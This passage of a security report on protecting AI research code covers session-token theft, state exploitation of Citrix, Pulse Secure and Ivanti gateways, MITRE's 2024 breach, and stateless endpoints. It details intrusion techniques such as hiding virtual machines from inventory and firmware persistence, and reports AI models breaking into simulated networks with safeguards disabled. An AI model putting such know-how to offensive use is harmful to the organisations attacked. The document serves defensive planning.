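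Organisations can limit the inconvenience to fewer people. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions sorts privileged users into four tiers by how much damage their accounts could do. Its *Privileged users security policy* requires these workstations only for the top two tiers, which cover control of the entire organisation and of critical data, applications and cloud services. At an AI company, the people who run the management plane and anyone who can change the code that guards the weights clearly belong in those tiers. It is less clear whether 500 researchers do, and including them would cost more. A cheaper option for them may be an endpoint that keeps no state, which leaves malware fewer places to survive a restart.

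SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) says companies constantly violate the rule because modern login systems are so interconnected that one weak dependency can open a path to a strong system. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells software for finding such paths, but LastPass's linked vaults are a good example of one.

### Which defences stop which attack

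Companies that can't give everyone a clean device use other measures, most of which work better against an attacker who has copied a token than against one who is using the laptop itself.

| Defence | Token copied to another computer | Attacker working through the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Doesn't help after login | Doesn't help after login |
| Device-bound token | Stops it once the current short-lived cookie expires | Doesn't stop it |
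| Device attestation | Stops it if the service keeps checking after login | Catches only malware that changes what the check measures |
| Fresh approval for sensitive actions | Stops those actions | Stops them if the user can see the true request on a separate device |
| Short sessions | Limit how long the token works | Make the attacker wait for the next login |

A *hardware security key* stores a private key that never leaves the device. It signs login requests only for the genuine website, usually after the user touches it. An attacker therefore can't log in with only what a keylogger or fake login page captures. But after a successful login, the service issues a token that works without the key. The ICO reports that LastPass has since given physical keys to all employees. In 2022, these would have blocked the second attacker only if LastPass had also stopped accepting trusted-device cookies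 instead of a key.

*Device-bound tokens* address the copying directly. In Google's version for Chrome, Device Bound Session Credentials, the laptop's security chip creates a pair of keys when a session starts and keeps the private one. The website issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove that it still has access to the private key before it gets a new one. A thief who copies a cookie therefore can't renew it. Ackerman and colleagues argue that hardware is necessary because software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies. They report a significant drop in session theft in Google's early tests but give no figure.

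Chrome for Windows now uses the system by default for Google's business customers, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Each website has to add support, and several gaps remain:

- In April 2026, Google was still developing a way to carry the binding through single sign-on, the kind of session that CircleCI lost.
- Chrome sometimes skips the check, for example when the security chip is busy, and uses an older long-lived cookie if the website has kept one. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* lists the circumstances. A website that still accepts the long-lived cookie by itself presumably leaves thieves something to steal.
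- About 60% of Windows installations have a suitable chip, according to Feisty Duck's *Google debuts device bound session credentials against session hijacking*. A company that buys its own laptops can make sure that they all do.
- The system protects browser sessions. Remote desktop programs and SSH need their own equivalents.

W3C's draft web standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, states that the method won't prevent access while the attacker is on the user's device. The private key stays in the chip, but any program running as the user can probably still use the chip to sign. The guarantee also assumes that the device was clean when the session began. The method wouldn't have stopped someone who was content to work through the laptop, but it is still a real improvement. The attacker can no longer work from a different computer or sell the session to someone else, and has to keep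 malware running on a machine that the company can inspect.

With *device attestation*, the laptop's security chip signs a report on the software that loaded at start-up, and the login service checks the report against expected values. Many companies use a weaker check, in which management software reports whether the laptop has its updates and antivirus. Either check could have blocked the LastPass engineer's home computer, but both do little against malware that runs as an ordinary program after start-up and that the antivirus doesn't detect. CircleCI's antivirus missed the malware on its engineer's laptop, so that laptop would probably have passed.

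Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* recommends checking both the user and the device for every session. If the service checks only at login, an attacker can copy the token afterwards and use it without a device check.

*Fresh approval* requires the user to authenticate again, or a colleague to agree, before a sensitive action. After its breach, CircleCI added authentication steps for production access to guard against stolen sessions that had already passed two-factor login. If the engineer had needed to touch a security key for each new production token, the stolen cookie alone would not have been enough to get one.

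Malware on the laptop can try to get around an approval step by changing what the user sees. Bybit's staff approved their transfer, but the altered website showed them a harmless one. Approval is much more reliable if a second device displays exactly what the user is approving and the user reads it. People stop reading when there are too many requests, as Anthropic found with its coding agent. A company can therefore require approval for creating a production token or exporting a repository, but hardly for opening a file, which may be all that an attacker who wants insights needs.

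*Short sessions* reduce the value of a copied token. The UK's Cabinet Office limits privileged sessions to 12 hours. If the malware at CircleCI stole the cookie on the day it arrived, a 12-hour limit would have made that cookie useless before the first recorded intrusion three days later. But the malware was still there and could have stolen the next cookie. Safe already required a new second factor every 12 hours, and its attackers still changed the website 15 days after compromising the laptop. Twelve hours is also plenty of time to copy code, since a 10-megabyte codebase takes less than a second at 100 megabits a second.

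If an attacker is working inside a live session, the company can only limit what each account can reach and cut off suspicious sessions quickly. Microsoft suggests aiming to resolve incidents involving privileged access almost immediately and all others within a few minutes. LastPass, by contrast, took 18 days to get the alert to the right team.

### From the workspace back to the laptop

An infection can also spread from the workspace to the laptop. OpenAI's incident in July 2026 began inside a research environment, and a workspace that runs untested code and AI agents all day may well have a higher risk of infection than the laptop connected to it. Once on the laptop, an attacker can reach whatever else the researcher logs in to, including systems that the workspace's network filters would have blocked.

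Pixel streaming gives an attacker on the remote machine few ways to reach the laptop, since the laptop mainly receives pictures. This is why the NCSC accepts a remote desktop as one way to browse down, and expects malware on the remote machine to have difficulty reaching the clean device. But the connection program still processes data from a possibly hostile machine. In 2019, the security company Check Point found flaws in several remote desktop programs that let a malicious server attack the computer connecting to it. In Microsoft's program, the flaw was in the shared clipboard. When the user pasted files, the server could place extra ones elsewhere on the laptop. Microsoft at first declined to fix this and later issued patches. With drive redirection, an attacker doesn't need a flaw, because the remote machine has access to the laptop's files by design. Turning off redirection therefore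 protects the laptop as well as the code.

A remote editor is a weaker barrier because part of it runs on the laptop and is closely integrated with the part in the workspace. Microsoft warns users of Visual Studio Code's SSH extension that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on their own computer, and tells them to connect only to machines they trust. Agent forwarding adds to the risk by letting the workspace use the researcher's key.

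Running the editor in a browser tab is probably safer for the laptop. Browsers are designed to handle hostile websites, so they isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. A company that lets AI agents run code in some workspaces has a good reason to prefer the browser version or pixel streaming there, even if it allows the desktop editor elsewhere.

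## State attacks on Citrix, Pulse Secure and Ivanti gateways

Someone who takes over one researcher's laptop gets what that researcher can reach, but the gateway handles everyone's logins. Since 2019, hackers working for governments have repeatedly broken into gateways from the same few manufacturers. A company that keeps code off laptops will also be slower to switch off a suspect gateway, because doing so stops most of the work, whereas staff with local copies could carry on.

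Most of these gateways are VPN appliances. A virtual private network (VPN) carries a laptop's traffic into the internal network through an encrypted tunnel, and an appliance is a physical device or virtual machine that comes with the vendor's software installed. Users often connect to virtual desktops through Citrix's NetScaler. Ivanti bought Pulse Secure in December 2020 and renamed its VPN Ivanti Connect Secure, so the Pulse Secure and Ivanti attacks targeted the same product line.

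### Why states go after them

A gateway has to accept messages from anyone on the internet, because it can't identify users until they log in. An attacker who finds a flaw in the code that handles those first messages doesn't need to trick an employee or infect a laptop, and can use the same flaw against thousands of organisations.

Appliances are also hard to inspect. Customers generally can't install the security software they use on laptops and servers, and must rely on checks the vendor provides. *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, published in February 2024 by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, warns that investigators may get only limited evidence from some models because the vendor encrypts the system. It suggests examining the machines around the gateway instead.

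An intruder in a gateway can also steal passwords. CISA's staff attacked a copy of Ivanti's software in an isolated laboratory network to see how far an intruder could get. They recovered the password of the Windows domain administrator, who controls every account and computer in an organisation, because someone had saved it during setup. They also recovered the passwords of users who were logged in and, from backups on the appliance, those of users who had logged in earlier. A company whose gateway is breached should therefore assume that the intruder has the password of every researcher who has logged in through it.

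A gateway is also a convenient base for further attacks. Its connections to internal machines look normal because it routinely makes them. CISA found that intruders had used remote desktop and login tools that came with the Ivanti appliance.

### Files, tokens and commands

Three classes of flaw account for nearly all the damage. One is file disclosure, which lets an outsider read files stored on the gateway. If those files include passwords, the outsider can log in as an ordinary user without changing anything on the gateway.

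A memory disclosure flaw makes the gateway return fragments of its working memory along with a normal reply, and these fragments can contain session tokens. Stealing a token this way has the same effect as stealing it from a laptop, but the attacker can collect tokens from many users without touching their laptops.

The third class combines a login bypass with command execution. The first flaw lets the attacker reach functions meant for logged-in users, and the second makes the gateway run the attacker's commands. Some flaws do both on their own. The attacker then controls the gateway and can alter its login page to record passwords, install a hidden backdoor, or connect to machines on the internal network.

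### Twelve flaws in six years

Each publicly known flaw gets a CVE identifier. The year in the identifier is the year the number was reserved, so an Ivanti flaw that became public in January 2024 has a 2023 number.

| Product | Identifier | What attackers gained | First known attacks | Public warning | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Secure | CVE-2019-11510 | Files, including passwords | August 2019 | 24 April 2019 | 24 April 2019 |
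| Citrix | CVE-2019-19781 | Command execution | January 2020 | 17 December 2019 | 19 to 24 January 2020 |
| Pulse Secure | CVE-2021-22893 | Login bypass and command execution | Before the warning | 20 April 2021 | 3 May 2021 |
| Citrix | CVE-2022-27518 | Command execution | Before the warning | 13 December 2022 | Same day |
| Citrix | CVE-2023-3519 | Command execution | June 2023 | 18 July 2023 | Same day |
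| Citrix ("CitrixBleed") | CVE-2023-4966 | Session tokens | Late August 2023 | 10 October 2023 | Same day |
| Ivanti | CVE-2023-46805 with CVE-2024-21887 | Login bypass and command execution | Early December 2023 | 10 January 2024 | From 31 January 2024 |
| Ivanti | CVE-2025-0282 | Command execution | Mid-December 2024 | 8 January 2025 | Same day |
| Ivanti | CVE-2025-22457 | Command execution | Mid-March 2025 | 3 April 2025 | 11 February 2025 |
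| Citrix ("CitrixBleed 2") | CVE-2025-5777 | Session tokens | June 2025 | 17 June 2025 | Same day |
| Citrix | CVE-2025-6543 | Command execution | Early May 2025 | 25 June 2025 | Same day |

(The Ivanti pair from January 2024 takes one row because attackers used the two together.)

In each row marked "Same day", attackers were using the flaw before the patch existed, which makes it a *zero-day*. They had about six weeks before the patch with CitrixBleed and about seven with the Citrix flaw of May 2025, so even a company that installed every update within an hour would have been exposed.

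Two of the patches came out before the first known attacks, Ivanti's for CVE-2025-22457 by about a month and Pulse Secure's for its 2019 flaw by about four months. Many customers still hadn't installed the Pulse Secure patch when the attacks began. In August 2019 the monitoring company Bad Packets scanned the internet and found about 14,500 gateways without it. In January 2020, when Citrix had published only a workaround for its own flaw, Bad Packets found more than 25,000 exposed Citrix gateways. Nobody has a good figure for how many of these vulnerable gateways attackers entered.

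American agencies later linked three states to both of these flaws. In September 2020, CISA published advisories on hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security and on a group based in Iran, and in April 2021 American agencies also named Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company FireEye reported that APT41, a Chinese group, tried to exploit the Citrix flaw and others against more than 75 FireEye customers in early 2020. Once a flaw like this is public, any capable state can use it, so the manufacturer's customers face hackers from several states at once.

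Mandiant, then part of FireEye, suspected that a group working for the Chinese government carried out the 2021 Pulse Secure attacks. The group had targeted American defence companies since August 2020, using older flaws as well as the new one. Mandiant based its suspicion partly on similarities to intrusions in 2014 and 2015 by a group called APT5. When Citrix patched its flaw in December 2022, the US National Security Agency said APT5 was able to attack Citrix gateways and published advice on detecting the group.

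The best-documented users of CitrixBleed were criminals rather than states. They included affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group, who used it against Boeing's parts business. Attackers also used it to steal data on nearly 36 million people from Comcast's Xfinity in the days after the patch came out. It is less clear who exploited the two Citrix flaws of 2025. The Dutch cybersecurity centre found that skilled attackers had used one of them against several critical organisations in the Netherlands and erased their traces. Amazon saw an advanced group use the other before the flaw was public, but neither Amazon nor the Dutch centre named a country.

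Outsiders can do little to check claims about who carried out these attacks. Investigators usually base such claims on malware and servers shared between attacks and on the choice of victims, some of which a careful attacker can imitate. The case against China is fairly strong for the Pulse Secure and Ivanti attacks because several investigators reached the same conclusion over several years. A company choosing a gateway doesn't need to know who was responsible, because any attacker who finds the same flaw can use it.

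### Ivanti in 2024

The security company Volexity detected the first known attack of the 2024 Ivanti attacks in early December 2023, when it saw someone moving suspiciously between machines on a customer's network. It traced the intruder to the customer's Ivanti gateway and published its findings on 10 January. Ivanti had no patch ready and offered a temporary workaround, which attackers bypassed, according to CISA. Ivanti later disclosed three more flaws, one of which (CVE-2024-21893) attackers were already using. It released the first patches on 31 January, three weeks after Volexity published its findings and about eight weeks after the first known attack.

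Attacks spread quickly once the flaws were known. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and was itself a victim, reports that over 1,700 organisations were compromised. The number may be somewhat lower, because Volexity's mid-January count of the same size was of appliances, and some organisations have several.

On 19 January, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to act, and on 31 January it told them to disconnect their Ivanti gateways within about two days. (The February advisory mistakenly dates the 19 January order to 9 February, when CISA supplemented it for the second time.) CISA was also a victim and took two of its own systems offline.

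Ivanti supplied an integrity checker, a tool that compares the files on a gateway with the ones that should be there. In several investigations, CISA found malicious programs on gateways that had passed this check. Attackers had also hidden evidence of the intrusion so that the gateway appeared untouched. In some cases, they then took over the victim's entire Windows domain.

CISA's laboratory tests suggested that an intruder could keep full control of a gateway through a factory reset. Ivanti objected that neither it nor its partners knew of a real case in which an attacker had kept access after both a reset and the updates. Both statements can be true, because CISA tested a virtual copy of the appliance, and attackers could evade the tool that would have revealed a real case. CISA advised organizations to assume that a skilled attacker might remain dormant on a reset device, and to consider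 whether to keep using the product.

### The breach at MITRE

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that security teams around the world use. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE Reveals Ivanti Breach By Nation State Actor* reports that MITRE started the catalogue after its previous major incident, 15 years earlier. This time, attackers entered NERVE, a network that provides storage, computing power and connections for unclassified research and prototyping with outside partners. NERVE resembles what an AI company would build for remote development, since researchers connected through an Ivanti gateway and used virtual machines running on VMware, a widely used system for dividing up physical servers.

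In MITRE's account, *Technical Deep Dive* (Crumpton, 2024), the first evidence of the intruder is from 31 December 2023, ten days before the flaws became public. MITRE had first dated the intrusion to January. The intruder took control of the gateway and hijacked the sessions of users who had already logged in, so multi-factor authentication didn't help. The intruder used the gateway's browser-based remote desktop feature to connect to machines inside the network.

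On 4 January the intruder explored the network. From the gateway, they communicated with vCenter, the console administrators use to manage VMware, and with several of the physical servers running it. They also logged in to several users' accounts and read bookmarks and shared files to learn how the network was organised.

By 5 January the intruders were using a stolen administrator account to control the virtual machines. On 7 January they created three new ones, named according to MITRE's own convention, and deleted one the same day. They also installed two programs that would let them return, including a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. This took a week and ended three days before the public warning. A patch on 10 January would have fixed the original vulnerability, but the intruders no longer needed it to get in.

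According to *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024), the new machines were hard to find because the intruder created some of them directly on the physical servers, bypassing the console, which kept them out of MITRE's inventory. They were connected to both the internet and the part of the network that administrators use. Many companies rely on disposable workspaces, but deleting every researcher's workspace each night would have left these machines running, because the deletion system had no record of them. Administrators can find such machines by comparing the console's list with what is running on each server. VMware's security team recommended Secure Boot, which checks a server's software as it starts and would have stopped the hidden machines from restarting with the server.

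The intruder sent data out of NERVE on 19 January, nine days after the warning. From mid-February to mid-March they kept exploring the virtual machines and tried and failed to enter MITRE's corporate network. SoS-VO's *VMware Abused in Recent MITRE Hack for Persistence, Evasion* reports that MITRE found signs of the intrusion only in April, more than three months after it began. MITRE took the whole research network offline and announced the breach on 19 April.

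MITRE had followed the recommendations of both Ivanti and the US government, but its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said they "were clearly not enough". Security Affairs reported that MITRE had strengthened the Ivanti system but missed the intruder's move into VMware. The recommendations mainly covered the gateway, which the intruder had already got past. The separation between NERVE and the corporate network held, though, and MITRE found no sign that the intruder had reached its core network or its partners. Ordinary researchers had no reason to connect to the VMware console, so a similar barrier between it and the gateway might have stopped the intruder on 4 January, or at least forced them to find another route.

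The intruder's traces overlapped with those of a group that Mandiant calls UNC5221 and links to Chinese espionage. MITRE blamed a Chinese state adversary after an investigation with the security company CrowdStrike and the police. In 2025 Google, which owns Mandiant, reported finding the same backdoor at American law firms and technology companies, where the intruders had been present for 393 days on average. They favoured systems that can't run ordinary security software, including VMware's, and Google thought they might use stolen source code to find new flaws.

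### What a patch leaves behind

Patching a gateway doesn't affect anything an attacker has already stolen. If a stolen session token is still valid after the update, the gateway will accept it because it can't distinguish the attacker from the legitimate user.

CitrixBleed showed most clearly that patching a gateway may not lock out attackers who have already broken in. A week after Citrix released the patch, Mandiant reported that attackers were using previously stolen sessions to access patched gateways. Citrix then told customers, many of whom had installed the patch and thought they were finished, to end all active sessions as well.

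A company has to patch the gateway first and then cancel every session, including any that the virtual desktop behind the gateway keeps open separately. If it cancels sessions before patching, users log back in and the attacker can steal their new tokens. A 12-hour session limit gives some protection to companies that forget to cancel sessions, since tokens stolen before the patch stop working by the next day.

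Stolen passwords can keep working long after a gateway is patched. In April 2020, CISA warned that attackers were still using passwords stolen through the 2019 Pulse Secure flaw to enter organisations that had patched it months earlier. For Ivanti, CISA told organisations to assume that attackers had every credential stored on an affected gateway, including those of *service accounts*, which programs use to log in to each other. Service account credentials are easy to overlook, and companies put off changing them because doing so can break the programs that depend on them.

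New passwords don't help if the attacker still controls the gateway and can record them as people type them. LastPass had the same problem with its engineer's vault. Attackers keep control of patched gateways often enough that it is worth planning for. In August 2023 the Dutch security company Fox-IT scanned for a backdoor that attackers had installed through that summer's other Citrix flaw. It found the backdoor on 1,828 gateways, of which 1,248 had been patched. The owners of those 1,248 had installed the patch after the attacker got in, and had probably not checked for signs of a break-in.

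After an attacker compromises a gateway, a company has to rebuild or replace it, patch it, cancel the sessions, change the credentials and the gateway's own keys, and search the internal network for anything the attacker left there. The search was the most important step for MITRE, and it is also the slowest. In a remote-only company, researchers may be unable to work until at least the first four steps are finished.

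Patches can help attackers find exploitable bugs. Ivanti fixed CVE-2025-22457 in February 2025, thinking it was a minor bug that nobody could exploit remotely. Mandiant believes that UNC5221 studied the update and found that the bug was exploitable after all. Attacks on unpatched gateways began about a month later, but customers who had postponed the update had no warning until April.

### What could replace the appliance

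In 2024, CISA advised avoiding VPNs that use proprietary protocols and preferring vendors that list the software components in their products and let customers restore a device from trusted media. CISA points out that if a gateway's software can alter the tool that checks it, the only sure remedy is to send the device back to the manufacturer. Norway's cybersecurity centre went further in May 2024 and recommended that organisations replace this web-based type of VPN by the end of 2025. There are four main alternatives, which a company can combine, though each still requires the company to trust something.

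An **identity-aware proxy** checks the user and the device before passing on each request to an internal application. Google developed this approach for its own staff after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009. Someone who gets through the proxy reaches one application, whereas a traditional VPN often gives people access to a large part of the network. A cloud company usually runs the proxy and can fix a flaw for all its customers within hours. Those customers have to trust the cloud company and the identity service that verifies users. In 2023, attackers got into the customer support system of Okta, a large identity service, and took files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files contained session tokens, which the attackers used to hijack the sessions of five customers.

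A company can remove the gateway from its own network by **opening connections only from inside**. The laptop and a small program next to the remote workspaces each connect out to a relay, which joins the two. The company's firewall can then refuse every incoming connection, so someone scanning the internet finds nothing to attack. Microsoft's Azure Virtual Desktop works this way. But the relay is still on the internet, and its operator now holds the position the gateway did. The company also has to allow outbound connections to the relay. If anyone can open an account on the relay, an intruder may be able to send data out through the same address, much as happened with Claude Cowork's allowlist.

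A **minimal open-source tunnel** still needs a machine facing the internet, but that machine runs very little code. WireGuard, the best-known example, had fewer than 4,000 lines when its author introduced it, few enough for one person to read. It doesn't reply to messages from anyone without a recognised key, so strangers can't easily tell that it is there. It also has no web pages or password form, which is where many of the gateway flaws were. The company still has to trust the keys on its laptops and the people who maintain the software. WireGuard recognises devices but has no login for users, so the company has to add one behind it, which can have its own flaws. Open-source code can also be sabotaged by the people who maintain it. In 2024 an engineer discovered, largely by luck, that a trusted volunteer had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that some Linux systems load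 as part of their remote login service.

A company can also keep its gateway and have it **admit only known devices**. Each laptop holds a certificate, ideally locked inside its security chip, and the gateway doesn't show even a login page to a device without one. This would keep out most people who scan the internet for a new flaw. It works only if the check runs before the vulnerable code, and the checking code is also exposed to attack. Security then depends on the laptops and the system that issues certificates. An attacker who already controls one researcher's laptop passes the check and can attack the gateway from there.

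Connections opened from inside the network, combined with a check on the device, look like the best starting point for an AI company protecting ordinary research code. The company gives up some control, but few companies can monitor an internet-facing system as closely as a large cloud provider can. A company worried about the provider itself, or about a government that can compel the provider, might prefer a small tunnel that it runs and inspects itself, on hardware it can wipe and rebuild from a known copy.

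To limit what intruders can do once they get through, MITRE recommends *micro-segmentation*, which divides a network into many small zones with a check between them. Crumpton adds authentication that continues throughout a session and remote checks on the state of the device. Any of the four replacements could have an undiscovered flaw. If the gateway can reach only the session broker and the workspaces, and not the tools that manage them, an intruder who breaks into it still has other defenses to get past.

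### Cheaper discovery of flaws

All the campaigns up to 2025 depended on people to find flaws, and finding a good zero-day in a gateway could take a skilled team months. Tests in 2026 suggest that AI models will make this faster and cheaper.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. That network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

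Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run cost $168, so an attacker in the second grade of RAND's scale, one capable professional with $10,000, could pay for 59 runs.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using them this way. The network had no defenders to notice an intruder or cut off a session. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The models' task was to break into a simulated company, which is different from finding a new flaw in a Citrix or Ivanti product.

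Results from the security company Irregular are closer to that task. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "elite". OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI said in the summer that it could not rule this out for Astra, and AISI thinks its own December result supports the rating.

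Vendors can also use such models, and one that searched its own code thoroughly might remove many flaws before anyone exploited them. Old appliance software probably still has many undiscovered flaws. But customers can't search a closed product in the same way, and once a vendor publishes a fix, a model can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. UNC5221 appears to have taken about a month to do this in 2025. CISA's advice to patch within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure already strained many organisations, and even that may soon be too slow for a machine exposed to the internet.

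## Zero clients and stateless machines in classified networks and on trading floors

An intruder who breaks into a laptop or gateway usually wants to keep access after a restart, which means leaving a program on the machine. A *stateless* endpoint has few places to store one. Each time it restarts, it discards any changes the user or an intruder made and returns to the same starting condition. Government agencies and banks have used such machines since at least the 2000s, mostly inside buildings they control.

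### How an endpoint can keep no state

A classic zero client is a small box with sockets for a network cable, screens, a keyboard and a mouse. Many contain a chip called Tera2, which only decodes the PCoIP streaming protocol. When the user switches the box on, it loads its *firmware*, the built-in software that operates it, from a small memory chip. It then gets a network address, contacts the session broker at an address saved by an administrator, and passes on the user's login. Once the broker assigns a workspace, the Tera2 chip decrypts and decodes the incoming pictures and sends them to the screens. The box has no drive, and the user can't install anything on it.

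Zero clients store firmware and settings, although Leostream, which sells software for connecting people to remote desktops, described them in 2024 as having no local storage or operating system. The firmware needs security updates like any other software. Support for the firmware of the previous generation, Tera1, ended in 2016, according to a notice on HP's website. Vendors also use the name "zero client" loosely. ClearCube's *What's Planned for PCoIP, Tera2 Zero Clients* says the company's "Zero+" clients run Linux, which would make them thin clients under Leostream's stricter definition.

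A read-only laptop gets a similar result from ordinary hardware. In a typical design, each piece of software checks the next one before running it:

1. The laptop's firmware starts from a chip on the main board. The chip also holds public keys belonging to the organisations whose software the laptop will accept.
2. The firmware checks the signature on the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system, and stops if someone has altered it. The boot loader then checks the core of the operating system.
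3. The rest of the system sits on a part of the drive that nothing may write to. Whoever built it computed a short fingerprint, or *hash*, of every small block, then hashes of those hashes, until one signed hash covered everything. The laptop repeats the calculation for each block it reads, so a single changed bit causes an error.
4. The system keeps temporary files in memory instead of on the drive.
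5. The laptop joins a network, and the connection program contacts the gateway.

A stateless machine that keeps the day's work only in memory loses it within seconds or minutes of a shutdown. Tails, a free Linux system popular with journalists, runs from a USB stick and discards everything at shutdown unless the user sets up an encrypted storage area. The US Air Force Research Laboratory used to distribute a similar system, Lightweight Portable Security, so that government staff could log in from home computers without leaving files on them.

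An office computer can work without a drive. A *diskless node* downloads its operating system from a server on the local network every time it starts, so it can't be used away from the office. Updates are very easy, but anyone who controls the server can give every machine a malicious operating system unless the machines check a signature first.

A locked-down browser device is probably the easiest of these to buy. A Chromebook, a laptop running Google's ChromeOS, checks its own software at start-up much as the read-only laptop does, and runs little besides a browser. It normally keeps each user's files encrypted between sessions, but an administrator can turn on a mode that erases all local user data at sign-out, including the cookies and saved pages left by a browser-based editor.

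### What an attacker can still change

Restarting a stateless laptop removes malware from memory but doesn't repair the flaw that let it in. If the attacker can use the same flaw again the next morning, the laptop is clean for only a few minutes a day. During a working session, the malware can record the screen or send its own commands as it would on any other laptop.

Firmware is the obvious place to hide malware permanently. In 2018 the security company ESET found that a Russian group had written malware called LoJax into the firmware chips of victims' computers, where it survived reinstalling the operating system and replacing the drive. Signature checks help, but a valid signature only identifies who made a program. In 2023 ESET described BlackLotus, malware that got past these checks by installing an old Microsoft boot program with a known flaw. Microsoft had signed the program years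 earlier, and the laptops still accepted it. A company that builds its own read-only system therefore also has to make its laptops reject old versions of it.

The settings saved on a zero client are a smaller target. Someone who changes the broker's address can send the user to a fake login screen, unless the administrator has configured the device to reject any server without the right certificate.

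Attackers can also target a zero client's keyboard and cables. A recorder hidden in the keyboard, or plugged in between the keyboard and the zero client, passes on exactly the signals it receives, so the zero client cannot detect it. A similar device on the screen cable copies the picture after the zero client has decrypted it. The $180 USB cable that RAND mentions could present itself as a keyboard and type commands into the remote session. A physical security key stops a thief from reusing a recorded password, but not from reading the rest of the recording. ClearCube advertises "unattackable security" for its clients, but nobody can guarantee that for a device with firmware and a keyboard cable.

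Tampering with a laptop's built-in keyboard and screen takes longer than plugging a device into the back of a desktop client, so a desktop client's security depends more on who can enter the room.

### NIST's optional control

The US government recommends thin endpoints to its agencies but does not require them. NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems includes one named "Thin Nodes", which CSF Tools reproduces in *SC-25*. Under this control, an organisation employs "minimal functionality and information storage" on whichever components it chooses. According to the guidance, components such as diskless nodes and thin clients reduce the need to secure every endpoint.

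NIST's baselines, the sets of controls it expects for systems of low, moderate and high impact, do not include SC-25. An agency can therefore use ordinary PCs to run a system whose failure would be catastrophic and still meet the high baseline. An agency that does adopt the control decides what "minimal" means. Because SC-25 is not specific to any building or kind of user, a company can easily adopt it, but a customer learns very little from the company's claim to follow it.

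### Several secret networks on one desk

Intelligence analysts use several networks that must never connect to each other, such as an unclassified one and SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information. Their desks filled up when they needed a separate computer for each network.

FedTech (2009) describes the Defense Intelligence Information System Trusted Workstation, a thin client created by General Dynamics. It runs NetTop2, a hardened form of Linux that uses technology licensed from the National Security Agency (NSA). The analyst opens Windows or Unix sessions on several networks from the same machine. Files stay on each network's servers, and the thin client has to stop anything from crossing between sessions.

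AFRL's SecureView instead gives each classification level its own virtual machine on an ordinary PC with Intel's vPro business features. According to Route Fifty's *Groundbreaking SecureView empowers intell analysts, protects data* (2013), the laboratory's team had to put all the networks on one computer without letting data jump between them. Video had to play well without slowing the agency's network, and technicians had to be able to set up a machine for a particular analyst within four hours. After six months of testing, the team settled on a *bare-metal hypervisor*, a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides it among several virtual machines, and modified one made by Citrix.

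A PC that keeps networks separate can still store files from them. Assured Information Security's *SecureView Overview* (2013) lists support for both thin clients, which keep files on a server, and "rich" clients, which do their computing locally. An analyst with a rich client may well have classified files on the PC, and someone who steals it gets whatever the disk encryption fails to protect.

Wetsig (2022) reports in *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government* that SecureView has more than 16,000 users, twice as many as in 2017, and that some sites run over 30 separate networks on one workstation. This is good evidence that people want fewer computers on their desks, but it doesn't show how well SecureView resists attacks. A serious flaw in the hypervisor could connect 30 networks that separate PCs would have kept apart.

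Physical security also protects these workstations. A screen that shows top-secret material has to be in a room approved for it, and guards check who goes in. An outsider has little chance of opening the case or attaching a keystroke recorder, and everyone who uses the machine has a clearance, so the software mainly has to keep one network's data out of another.

### Secret networks from a kitchen table

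Later, AFRL adapted SecureView for people outside such a building. AFRL's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) DeviceOne SecureView* offers access to classified networks from home or on the road. This is the government arrangement most like a researcher logging in from home. The laboratory's *Secure, Cost Effective Access to Multiple Independent Levels of Security* lists the three parts of the system: a SecureView device, an NSA scheme for sending classified traffic over commercial networks, and virtual desktops whose programs and storage are in SIPRNet's own data centre. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, software inside the device decrypts each network's traffic and SecureView passes it to the right virtual machine.

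The NSA scheme is called Commercial Solutions for Classified. NSA's *Capability Packages* explains that each package describes a design without naming products. An agency or its contractor selects commercial products that have passed the government's evaluation and assembles them as the package directs. The Mobile Access package covers devices connecting from outside.

Its central idea is to send traffic through one encrypted tunnel inside another. The two tunnels are independent, so a flaw in one product shouldn't expose the data. An intruder who took over the outer gateway through a flaw like those in Ivanti's and Citrix's products would still have to break into a second gateway to read the traffic. A company could do the same for its most sensitive workspaces without adopting any of the government's other measures.

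The NSA replaced the Mobile Access package with version 2.8.0 in March 2026. The new version adds encryption meant to resist quantum computers, which for now is an objective rather than a minimum requirement.

NSA allows for user devices that store data. A separate package covers stored data, and its March 2026 version adds a design with two layers of full-disk encryption, both in software. NSA also has an annex on continuously monitoring these systems and a draft on splitting the user's device into separate pieces of hardware. The option of storing nothing on the device dates back to at least July 2012, when the agency's *Mobility Capability Package* included a web-based service for "non-resident data", meaning data that stays off the phone.

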